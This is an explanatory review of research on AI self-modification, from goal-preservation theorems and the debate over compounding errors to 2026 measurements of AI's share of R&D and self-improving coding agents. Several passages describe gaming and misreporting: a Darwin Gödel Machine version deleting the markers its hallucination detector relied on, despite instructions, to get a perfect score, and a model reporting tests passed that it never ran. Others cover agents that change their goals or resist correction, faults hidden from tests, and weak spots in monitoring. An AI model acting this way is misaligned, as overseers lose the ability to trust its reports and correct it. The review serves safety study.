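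Eisenstat proposed a modification, Bayesian Logical Induction, that imposes extra consistency conditions on these long sentences, so that each day's change in prices counts as an ordinary update on learning the new prices. The conditions are too weak as they stand, because an inductor can satisfy them by being certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's. Any change is then an event to which it gave probability zero. Martín Soto suggested a further condition, that a reasoner should believe each instance of a general claim to the extent that it believes the claim. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some combination of such conditions would give a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 under computational uncertainty. An earlier attempt by Soto and Demski did not produce a tiling theorem, and they did not think the version of UDT it produced was very good.

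Demski has since tried another way to improve the 2025 theorems. In notes from October 2025 (abramdemski, 2025), he describes Garrabrant's suggestion to let instances of UDT communicate with one another. This might replace some of the coordination assumptions, since a button-presser that knows its other instance pressed green has every reason to press green too. Demski's first informal proof sketch was incorrect, and he discarded several formal drafts and started again.

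*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) returns to verification by studying agents that adopt a modification only after it passes a check. It places its results among the classical limits on what programs can decide. The best known of these is Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can determine, for every program it is given, whether that program's behaviour has a particular non-trivial property. These limits apply to checking modifications and do not settle what an agent with probabilistic beliefs would prefer.

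On his MATS page, Demski writes that perfecting decision theory is now a lower priority for him and that he wants to model something closer to what happens in AI laboratories. He sets aside updatelessness and uses two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other AI progress. He then asks when one should trust the other. The 2016 self-trust theorem does not cover this case because it relates an inductor's prices to its own later prices. A second inductor may have started from different beliefs and worked on different questions.

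## Do small errors grow over many self-modifications?

Errors need not grow if an agent optimises perfectly, because it has a reason to keep its goal intact however often it rewrites itself. An agent that optimises slightly imperfectly has no such guarantee. Whether its errors grow depends on how many risky changes it makes, whether their failures have a common cause, and how many mistakes somebody catches.

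### Why an agent would protect its goal

*The basic AI drives*, by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008), argued that almost all self-improving systems will try to protect their utility functions from modification, though some exceptional systems would want to change theirs. An agent that wants a road can expect more road to be built if its later versions also want one, so it counts a change of goal as a loss. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

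Everitt and colleagues turned this argument into theorems and looked for cases where it fails. At every step, the agent in their model chooses an action in the world and either the policy or the utility function that its next version will use. It can make any modification at any time, which a real system could not do. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts the future by a factor γ below 1, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much. Ordinary learning is not self-modification in this model, because an agent that follows one fixed learning rule has the same policy throughout.

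Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which differ in how they evaluate the future.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Present or modified (the result is the same) | Wants to change its goal |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident |
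| Realistic | Its present one | Whichever one the modification installs | Avoids harmful changes |

Suppose a chess-playing agent submits its moves through a text interface. A bug in the interface also lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent submits the command because it will then rate every future as perfect. In the worst case, it afterwards cares only about surviving and keeping anyone from restoring the old goal. An ignorant agent assumes it will play just as well with or without the command, so it has no reason to prefer either option. A realistic agent doesn't submit the command because it foresees that its next version would have no reason to win.

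The theorem for realistic agents states that if the initial policy π₁ is optimal, then every later policy π_t does equally well by the original utility function:

$$Q_1\big(h\,\pi_t(h)\big)=Q_1\big(h\,\pi_1(h)\big)$$

for every history h that the agent actually reaches. Here Q₁ is the expected discounted utility of an action, measured by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the present policy chooses optimally but installs a successor that would choose badly after some observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so it expects less utility from this successor than from keeping π₁. Installing the successor was therefore not optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

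This protection is limited. The chess agent could still tamper with the program that reports the score, because that doesn't change its utility function. The drive can also work against designers who know they don't fully understand what people value. If they build an agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns those values, a realistic agent will have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring its environment if exploration lowers its expected utility.

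The theorem also requires the agent to choose the best action every time and to know what each modification will do to it. No agent in a complicated environment is likely to manage that.

### The cost of being almost optimal

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the model but replaced the perfect agent with imperfect ones, and studied how much utility an agent can lose through four kinds of imperfection. They measured the loss at step t as the utility attainable from that step onwards minus the utility the agent will get, without discounting for steps already passed. The maximum loss is 1/(1 − γ), the value of a perfect future.

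| Agent | Imperfection | Bound on the loss at step t |
|---|---|---|
| ε-optimiser | Chooses a course whose expected utility, seen from the start, is up to ε below the best | $\min\left(\dfrac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\dfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ |
| ε-misaligned | Its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step | $\dfrac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$ |
| ε-ignorant | Its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by up to ε | $\dfrac{2}{1-\gamma}-\dfrac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$ |
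| Impatient | It discounts by γ when the right factor is a higher number γ* | roughly $\dfrac{2(\gamma^*)^{k}-1}{1-\gamma^*}$ |

In the last row, k is the number of steps it takes for the agent's discounting to halve the value of a reward. The approximation holds when γ is close to 1.

Only the first bound contains t. The other three agents optimise perfectly, but with slightly wrong beliefs or goals, and they see no advantage in making themselves worse by those standards. Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies to them, so their original mistake persists but doesn't grow.

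The first bound follows from how the agent sees the future at the start. If it will have lost an amount δ by the standards of step t, that loss counts as only γ^(t−1)δ from the standpoint of step 1. An ε-optimiser can accept anything that costs it at most ε by its initial reckoning, so

$$\gamma^{t-1}\delta\le\varepsilon,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \delta\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}.$$

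With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the maximum value of the future is 100. If the agent's error ε is 0.1, a thousandth of that maximum, the bound on the loss grows tenfold about every 229 steps and reaches 100 after about 690. Making the agent ten times more accurate delays this by only about 229 steps. The bound grows faster with heavier discounting. If γ is 0.9 and the error is again a thousandth of the maximum, the bound reaches the maximum after about 66 steps.

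This can happen to a simple agent that gets 1 for the right action at each step and 0 for the wrong one. The agent arranges to become a program that always chooses the wrong action from step 689 onwards. Measured from the first step, it loses less than 0.1 out of 100, so it still qualifies as an ε-optimiser, but it gets 0 at every step from 689 on. If an agent couldn't replace its policy, and its choice in every situation was within ε of the best, it would never lose more than ε at any step.

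The bound also holds only on average. In an example adapted from Tětek and colleagues, an alarm has a one in a thousand chance of sounding at the first step, and if it sounds, the agent rewrites itself to do the wrong thing forever. Nearly everything is lost in that case, but the expected loss is 0.099, which is small enough for the same agent to accept.

The growth in these results comes from discounting, though they can sometimes be misread as a proof that mistakes multiply from one version to the next. A careless agent that hardly values the distant future can sacrifice it and lose little by its own standard. With γ at 0.999, the bound takes about 2,300 steps to grow tenfold. Tětek and colleagues grant that the deterioration needn't worry someone who cares that little about the future. They think it becomes serious when designers care about the long run and discount only because the calculation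 is otherwise too hard, which seems the more likely reason for discounting.

A loss that stays constant can still be large. With γ at 0.99, an agent whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step loses at most 2 out of 100. If its probabilities are wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, the bound on the loss is 99.5, and the true worst case is at least half of that. An agent that discounts by 0.98 when the correct factor is 0.99 can lose about 42. A perfect optimiser with inaccurate beliefs may therefore do worse for hundreds of steps than a careless optimiser with accurate ones.

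Tětek and colleagues studied worst cases and did not claim that a typical agent would do so badly. They assumed that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. They also wondered whether an agent that could reason explicitly about its own fallibility would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model, such reasoning wouldn't necessarily help, because it would be subject to the same errors.

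### Repetition

Small risks also add up without any discounting, as in Yudkowsky's argument about independent risks. If each modification has a 99 per cent chance of preserving the goal, ten in a row all do so about 90 per cent of the time, a hundred about 37 per cent of the time, and a thousand only about once in 23,000. To be 99 per cent sure of a billion modifications, a system would need a failure rate p such that

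$$(1-p)^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}=0.99,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p\approx 10^{-11}.$$

That is one failure in a hundred billion.

Fallenstein used this figure in an interview about why MIRI was studying mathematical logic (Muehlhauser 2013, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*), but said such a low rate was sufficient but not strictly necessary. Muehlhauser had raised an objection by Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, who said that logic would not be his first tool for this problem. Steinhardt would start with a martingale, which he described as a process that "somehow manages to correlate all of its failures with each other".

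In probability theory, a martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. If the gambler starts with $1, cannot go into debt and wants to reach $100, her chance of ever getting there is at most 1 per cent, however many rounds she plays. If reaching $100 stands for the corruption of an AI system's goal, the total risk stays at or below 1 per cent even though every step involves chance.

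Fallenstein accepted that this gives some extra room for error, but replied that a system would still need extremely high confidence in most of its rewrites. That seems right, because the bound fails if the danger rises even slightly on average at each step, and somebody has to show that it doesn't.

Engineers can't get this confidence from testing when the chain is a billion steps long. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below one in a hundred billion, they would need about three hundred billion trials without a failure. They would also have trouble running the right trials. Fallenstein's question was whether a rewrite that a young AI system is considering will still have the intended results once the system has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system. Nobody can simulate that without already having the resources. The only way Fallenstein knew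 of to reach extreme confidence in such abstract conclusions was formally verified proof.

Like Yudkowsky, Fallenstein did not demand this level of certainty for every change. An AI system might rely on experience when it alters its image processing, because it can recover from mistakes there, but it should not when it alters the code that checks whether future rewrites still follow the same goal. The figure of a billion therefore matters less than it seems, since most of those rewrites might never touch that code.

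### A brain that edits itself

Muehlhauser and Fallenstein agreed that people are a poor guide to whether an AI system could keep its values through self-modification without proofs. Muehlhauser had raised the point that people seem to change their minds all the time without proofs and without losing their values, but both agreed that people's values do change. Muehlhauser's own move from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism changed how he weighed evidence and argument, but as far as anyone knows his brain kept using the same basic learning mechanisms. Fallenstein expected a self-improving AI system to make changes far more fundamental than those that separate people from chimpanzees.

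In a 2013 online discussion, Fallenstein used a thought experiment to try to pin down the disagreement with Steinhardt. Suppose someone makes a detailed computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain, and the emulated Steinhardt sets out to become superintelligent while keeping his values. He makes billions of changes to himself, most of them small, and uses careful but imperfect human reasoning to decide which are safe.

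Fallenstein expected one of two outcomes. In one, the emulation ends up with very different values or stops working. In the other, it thinks hard about how sure it needs to be of each change, finds that it can't be that sure, and doesn't make a billion of them. Fallenstein knew of no way for a person to become sure enough except by using formally verified proofs. But Fallenstein said the Löbian obstacle would look less important in practice if someone made a convincing case that an emulation could manage with ordinary reasoning.

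Steinhardt did not accept this as the main point of disagreement. He objected that the argument for studying Löb's theorem was very abstract, and that the concrete examples he knew from AI and program verification counted against it. For instance, he suggested that an AI system could restrict itself to modifications that are easy to check. It might divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list which groups could follow each one. Verifying a property of the modified program would then be a routine calculation.

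Fallenstein thought such tools suited questions like whether a loop will end, but not the problem behind the Vingean principle, because an early AI system would have to approve a chain of versions in which the millionth is built on principles the early system can't understand.

Steinhardt agreed, with some hedging, that he expected there to be a form of reasoning that is closer to human thought than to logic, avoids Löb's theorem, and is still safe enough. Neither gave an example that settled the question. The thought experiment does show that Fallenstein's second outcome is a way to avoid the problem, because an emulation can make fewer changes if a billion would be too risky.

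### Christiano's count

This is where Christiano attacks the argument. In his essay on Arbital, he calls talk of billions of changes misleading and thinks that even in an extreme case the right number is in the tens. An improvement of 30 per cent in efficiency is fairly modest for a significant change to software, and ten of them give

$$1.3^{10}\approx 13.8$$

times the original efficiency. Thirty would give a factor of about 2,600. Christiano thinks bugs are not catastrophic before AI systems do most of the design work. Once they do, it takes only a few such changes to increase their design ability so much that the earlier work becomes obsolete.

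A system may find its 30 per cent improvement in thousands of small pieces. Christiano suggests collecting them and deploying them together, which he estimates would slow progress by less than 25 per cent and probably by much less. The loss is greatest just before a batch is deployed, when the system works at 1/1.3 of the speed it could have had, or about 23 per cent slower. The average loss is smaller. If the rate of improvement is proportional to current efficiency, batching makes the process about 13 per cent slower overall.

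The fewer times a system modifies itself, the higher the failure rate it can tolerate per modification. Being 99 per cent sure that thirty independent modifications all succeed requires a failure rate of at most about one in 3,000 for each, compared with one in a hundred billion for a billion modifications. About 9,000 trials without a failure would establish the one-in-3,000 rate with 95 per cent confidence, if the trials resembled the real case.

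However, batching does not remove risk by itself. Suppose a batch contains a thousand edits, each with an independent one in 100,000 chance of corrupting the goal. The batch then carries a risk of about 1 per cent, the same as if the system had deployed the edits one at a time. Christiano replies that ordinary software also bundles many small features, and that related changes tend to fail together. If all thousand edits depend on the same assumption, they are likely to be all safe or all unsafe, and the risk of the batch may be close to that of a single edit.

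The main benefit of batching changes is more thorough checking, because there is time to examine each of tens of releases at length, but not each of a billion. Christiano proposes that earlier versions watch their successors at work. When a change brings only a small gain in productivity, the old system can also consider the new one's arguments and evaluate its output. He adds that a system would have to work out when deception would benefit it, and that its overseers could monitor this calculation too.

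The figure of tens of self-modifications covers only the period in which today's kind of work becomes obsolete. Later systems will also have successors, so the total risk stays low only if those systems make dangerous mistakes less and less often, or correct them. Christiano expects them to be able to do this, as part of a broader argument that AI systems could handle the problem themselves.

### Checks that fail together

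Christiano's reply depends on the failures of many related changes coinciding, because that lowers the total risk. But he also says that an unanticipated situation is unlikely to cause bugs in several supervisory systems at once, which requires those systems to fail independently.

Both could be true, but the second is doubtful when the checkers are earlier versions of the system they are checking. Suppose three earlier versions inspect a successor and each misses one fault in ten. If they miss faults independently, only one fault in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same faults, one in ten gets past, and the second and third checkers add nothing. Versions that descend from one another may well miss the same faults, since each helped design the next or passed on most of its code.

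A shared flaw may even count in a successor's favor, because versions of a system that have inherited the same slightly wrong goal will all approve a successor that has it too. Their agreement then looks like evidence of safety.

A fault is even harder to catch if the system hides it. Most bugs aren't hidden during tests, so more testing usually finds more of them. But if a modification changes a system's goal and leaves it capable, the system may have a reason to behave well whenever it recognises a test. Passing ten thousand tests is then weak evidence, because the faulty system would pass them too.

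Christiano thinks such faults are the worst case but easier to avoid than ordinary bugs. He thinks bugs cause the most trouble in computer security, where an adversary searches for improbable corner cases, and he sees no such adversary in AI design. The nearest equivalent is an AI system's own drive to maximise its goals, but he doesn't think the two are similar in the relevant way. He also argues that designers can choose robust designs, so that the programs between a good system and a competent deceiver either don't work or are obviously malignant.

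That last argument would be strong if designers could show that the gap exists. They might at least try for a program written line by line, but it is much harder for a neural network whose goals come from training, because nobody can list the designs close to it. How often training produces a self-concealing fault is an empirical question, and the experiments on drift in language models are more direct evidence about it than either side's intuitions from 2013.

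### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement comes down to numbers. Let n be the number of consequential steps, meaning changes that could affect the goal or the code that protects it. Let p be the chance that such a step introduces a lasting fault, and d the share of those faults that a check catches before they do irreversible harm. If the steps are independent, the goal survives them all with probability

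$$\big(1-p(1-d)\big)^n.$$

With thirty steps and p at 1 per cent, the chance of survival is about 74 per cent if nobody catches any faults, 97 per cent if checks catch nine in ten, and 99.7 per cent if they catch ninety-nine in a hundred. With a billion steps and the same p, a 99 per cent chance of survival would require checks that miss only one fault in a billion. Christiano's optimism is reasonable for a chain of thirty steps, but a chain of a billion would justify Fallenstein's demand for proofs.

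Developers can partly observe n by recording which changes affect a system's goals or safeguards, but they would have to decide what counts as one step. A single training run makes a huge number of small adjustments to a network, but they all serve the same training objective, so treating each as an independent risk would greatly overstate the danger. A system that edits its own code all day and deploys each edit immediately is closer to the case that worried Fallenstein.

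Researchers can test how often earlier versions of a system catch faults in a successor, and whether they miss the same ones, by planting known faults and recording which ones each version misses. If the misses overlap heavily, adding more checkers of the same kind will not help much, and the developers need people or unrelated systems to do some of the checking.

The value of d is the hardest to estimate because it differs between kinds of fault. Checks that catch 99 per cent of ordinary bugs may catch almost none of the faults that actively evade detection. To measure d for these faults, researchers would have to plant some that evade the checks as skilfully as any the system itself could create.

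## How much of the design of their successors do AI systems do today?

As of autumn 2026, AI systems do much of the work of building their successors at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and at OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT. People at both companies still choose what to build and whether to release it. The first premise of the case for Demski's side, that AI systems will do most of the work of designing their successors, is already close to true of writing code but not of making decisions.

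Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that these are "patchy, voluntary releases". Even in the main outside check, from November 2026, Anthropic could remove whatever it considered confidential.

### Code, experiments and judgement

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic counts the lines of production code that it can trace to Claude, and it thinks the figure is somewhat low because other software generated some of the remaining lines. The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity,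 not quality.

Claude is also good at experiments when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These speedups depend on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so they don't mean that Anthropic trains its real models 52 times faster.

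Choosing what to try next is harder for AI systems. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. The figure for the best model of November 2025 was 51 per cent. But in 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Because the first set includes only researchers' poor choices and the second only their good ones, a fair comparison would fall somewhere in between.

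In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which Claude agents carried out an open-ended research project from start to finish. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic says large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

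In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a more direct measure of who does the work. Anthropic described the index as a prototype in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and plans to update it regularly. The index uses a scale developed by the research institute Epoch AI. Separately, Epoch AI has divided AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one.

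According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. The levels that matter most here are the top three:

- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI performs large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads":** AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5, full autonomy:** AI finds a problem, works out what to do about it, then develops, tests and deploys a solution.

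Anthropic rated its AI research and development by examining internal records, including Slack messages. It found that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work it measured had reached AL5.

A person writes the prompt, which may already contain the most important decision, so "leads" does not mean that Claude decides what the next Claude should be like. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent can also make the underlying change look more abrupt than it was. The index counts a task only once Claude goes from collaborating to leading, so a modest improvement can add many tasks at once.

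Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI. There is no standard method for measuring AI's share of the work, so a figure of 26 per cent from another company might mean something different. Written records may also miss decisions that people reach in conversation, which would make Claude's share look larger than it is.

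OpenAI makes a comparable claim. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities. Such a system would rank at roughly AL3 or AL4 on Anthropic's scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI's next target is an AI researcher by March 2028, and that the company says it is "making strong progress" towards it.

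### Has AI doubled the pace?

If AI does so much of the work, the companies should be making progress faster. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September it again found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the August report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

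METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

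The main public evidence is a combined score on many benchmarks (standard tests of ability). Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of calculating this gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the combined score covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would exaggerate the acceleration.

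METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to

$$1+0.8\times(2-1)=1.8$$

times the old rate. METR's central guess is therefore compatible with Anthropic's September finding, because that finding concerned only the part of the speedup due to AI. At the top of METR's range the two conflict, since a tripled pace would put AI's contribution at 2.6. METR also had data on models that Anthropic had not yet released, which raised its estimate above the 1.7 that Anthropic had given in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5.

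Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is some support for the figure, because Anthropic had publicly given a lower one in August.

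Staff surveys produce much larger numbers. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees using its best internal model put themselves at around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey, whose sample was small and whose questions were too coarse. Even accurate answers would not imply that the whole company moves 12 times as fast. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speedup is

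$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}.$$

This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If k is 12, s needs to be only about 55 per cent for the company to work twice as fast overall, so workers can be right about how much faster their own tasks go even if the company's speed only doubles. Anthropic has met this limit, because its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

### A faster process is not yet a self-sustaining one

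Recursive self-improvement in the sense that I. J. Good described requires each improvement to lead to more improvement. Suppose that AI brings about one unit of progress, and that this speeds up later research enough to yield g further units, which yield g² more, and so on. If g is below 1, the total is

$$1+g+g^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-g}.$$

With g at 0.5, the feedback dies away after doubling the original gain. If g is 1 or more, the feedback sustains itself until something else, such as computing power, runs short. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the feedback in AI research was not yet self-sustaining, which implies that g was below 1.

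METR's later finding doesn't refute this, because a company can double its pace with g below 1. Estimating g requires knowing how much each gain in capability speeds up research and how quickly further gains become harder to find. About a year of faster progress, with an error range as wide as METR's, is not enough to distinguish a single jump in speed from the start of a continuing acceleration.

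METR, however, saw no sign of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. In the commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi takes this to mean that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But METR said it was not confident in its assessment and that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. The extrapolation also assumes that AI will get better at choosing research problems as quickly as it got better at writing code. Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce that ability, but argues that progress would keep compounding without it because most advances are incremental.

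Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for risks from automated R&D. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

### Drexler's forecast

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that self-transforming agents have no natural role in recursive improvement. AI gets better because people try out algorithms, collect data, build tools, and train and test systems. AI can take over these tasks one at a time, and each better tool speeds up the next round of work. If AI eventually does all of them, the result is recursive improvement of the technology available to developers, and no agent has to rewrite itself or want its successor to share its goal. Drexler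 still saw a risk that people could use the same technology to build dangerous agents.

He described the overall process well. Claude writes code and runs experiments within a company, and a new model comes out of a new training run, not from Claude editing itself. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, each working on part of a much larger effort. The progress from code completion to whole experiments also happened task by task, as he expected.

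Drexler imagined a wide range of services, each suited to a bounded task, but Anthropic uses the same family of general-purpose models for almost everything. Claude writes the code, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change for faults, and Claude rated the records behind the automation index. Copies of a single model may share a flaw and miss it in one another's work, whereas using separate specialised tools would give a company some protection from a flaw in any one of them.

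Drexler's argument also concerns how AI systems improve, and it does not settle what they pass on to their successors. Anthropic warns that the rare cases of misalignment in present models could compound as those models build their successors. This could happen through the data and code that a model contributes, even if the model has no goal of preserving anything. Whether it does happen has to be tested in experiments with models that train other models.

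### Where the formal models stop fitting

No AI system today decides whether to build its successor, unlike the agent in the tiling models. People choose the data, the training objective and the size of the run. Optimisation then adjusts billions of numbers inside the network until its outputs score well. People test the new model and decide whether to release it, without any agent proving anything about it.

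If a company gave an AI system the authority to approve its successors, some but not all of the assumptions that fail here would hold.

| Assumption in the tiling models | Laboratories today | If an AI system approved successors |
|---|---|---|
| One agent decides whether the successor will exist | Fails: people decide, with advice from many models | Holds |
| The agent judges the successor by its own goal | Fails: people apply the company's aims | Holds if training has given the system a stable goal |
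| The agent cannot foresee the successor's particular actions | Holds for the people in charge | Holds |
| The agent can prove, or be certain of, how the successor will make decisions | Fails: the evidence comes from tests | Still fails for neural networks |
| The successor turns out as its designer specified | Fails: training can have unexpected results | Still fails |

Because the system would approve successors based on test results rather than proofs, it would not face the Löbian obstacle in its original form. But its own goal and its attitude to its safeguards would affect which successors it approved, so the question behind tiling would still arise. Demski's newer model, in which one reasoner has to decide whether to trust a different one, is closer to this situation than the theorems about an agent and its copy.

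A company could also hand over approval without deciding to. Anthropic's offline monitoring flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases, or one in 2,000 of those flagged, reach a person. The company says an online monitor also checks every action before an agent carries it out. This may be the only practical way to supervise 30,000 agents, but it means automated systems already select which problems people see. If a manager approves a training run because a model has summarised the test results and recommended going ahead, the manager has formally made the decision but relied on the model's judgement.

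The 26 per cent figure measures who carries out the work, so it can't show this kind of change. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking both how much of the work AI does and whether oversight keeps pace with automation. For successor design, a company could record how often its staff reject a model's recommendation about a training run or a release. If they almost never do, the recommendations may be good, or the staff may have stopped checking them. The company would still have to find out which, for instance by planting some bad recommendations.

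## Do safety properties survive when AI systems modify themselves or train others?

In experiments, AI systems that modify themselves have mostly become less safe when nothing in the process tested for safety, but have mostly stayed as safe or become safer when each new version had to pass a safety check. Hardly any experiment has let a model decide whether to keep a safeguard, which is the situation that tiling theory describes.

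A safeguard can disappear through *accidental drift*, *optimisation against a flawed measure* or *deliberate choice*. In the first case, a rewrite of the road-building machine's steering code might accidentally break the rule that it must stop when a foreman tells it to. In the second, inspectors who choose among new versions by how reliably each one stops in a test yard may end up with a version that stops only there. In the third, the machine may work out that it would finish sooner without the rule and build a successor that lacks it. More and better tests are the natural remedy for drift and flawed measures, but a system that is trying to remove a safeguard may also try to defeat the tests.

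### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program. The agent runs on a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) never change. It can edit all the Python code that gives the model instructions and tools. It starts with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

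The system keeps an archive of working versions. In each iteration, a fixed procedure picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code to create a new version. The new version attempts a set of coding tasks and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it doesn't outscore its parent.

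After 80 iterations, the best version solved 50.0 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, compared with 20.0 per cent for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The gains came from changes such as editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and making several attempts at a task.

Two comparisons help explain the gains. When the starting agent made all the modifications, so that improvements never fed back into the process, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept only its latest working version, one bad change made later progress harder. The improvements also carried over to a different model: with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the core, the best version solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the starting agent.

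The researchers ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the code changes, and found no evidence of harmful behaviour. But the benchmarks measured coding ability, so a loss of safety would not have lowered a version's score. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a later agent of the same kind and states that its evolved versions had no dedicated safety audit.

### A perfect score for honesty

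In a separate run, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the machine to work on the problem of false reports. When Claude's input got very long, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect this, the researchers had the program write special markers into the log whenever the model really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool call. Each version attempted three coding tasks and was scored from 0 to 2. A score of 2 meant that the detector found no invented calls and the model used tools every time.

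One version scored 1.67 without cheating. Another scored 2.0 after only two modifications because it had removed the code that wrote the markers, even though its instructions had told it not to change the markers. The model could still invent tool results, but the detector could no longer catch this because it relied on the markers.

This is a clear case of optimisation against a flawed measure, but it is less clear whether the model meant to defeat the detector. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a "structured format", which a programmer might make for tidiness, and the scoring would have favoured the new version whatever the reason for the change. The researchers had also hidden the detector's code from the agent. When they left it visible, agents gamed the score more often, which suggests that the model sometimes did use information about the scoring.

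### What a test can guarantee

The original Gödel machine rewrites its own code only when it has proved that the change is useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, since even an extra tool may help one model and confuse another. Testing lets a system keep useful changes that nobody could prove useful, but it covers only a sample of situations, and a useless change can pass by luck. If a system tests 80 useless changes, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing, at least one will almost certainly pass.

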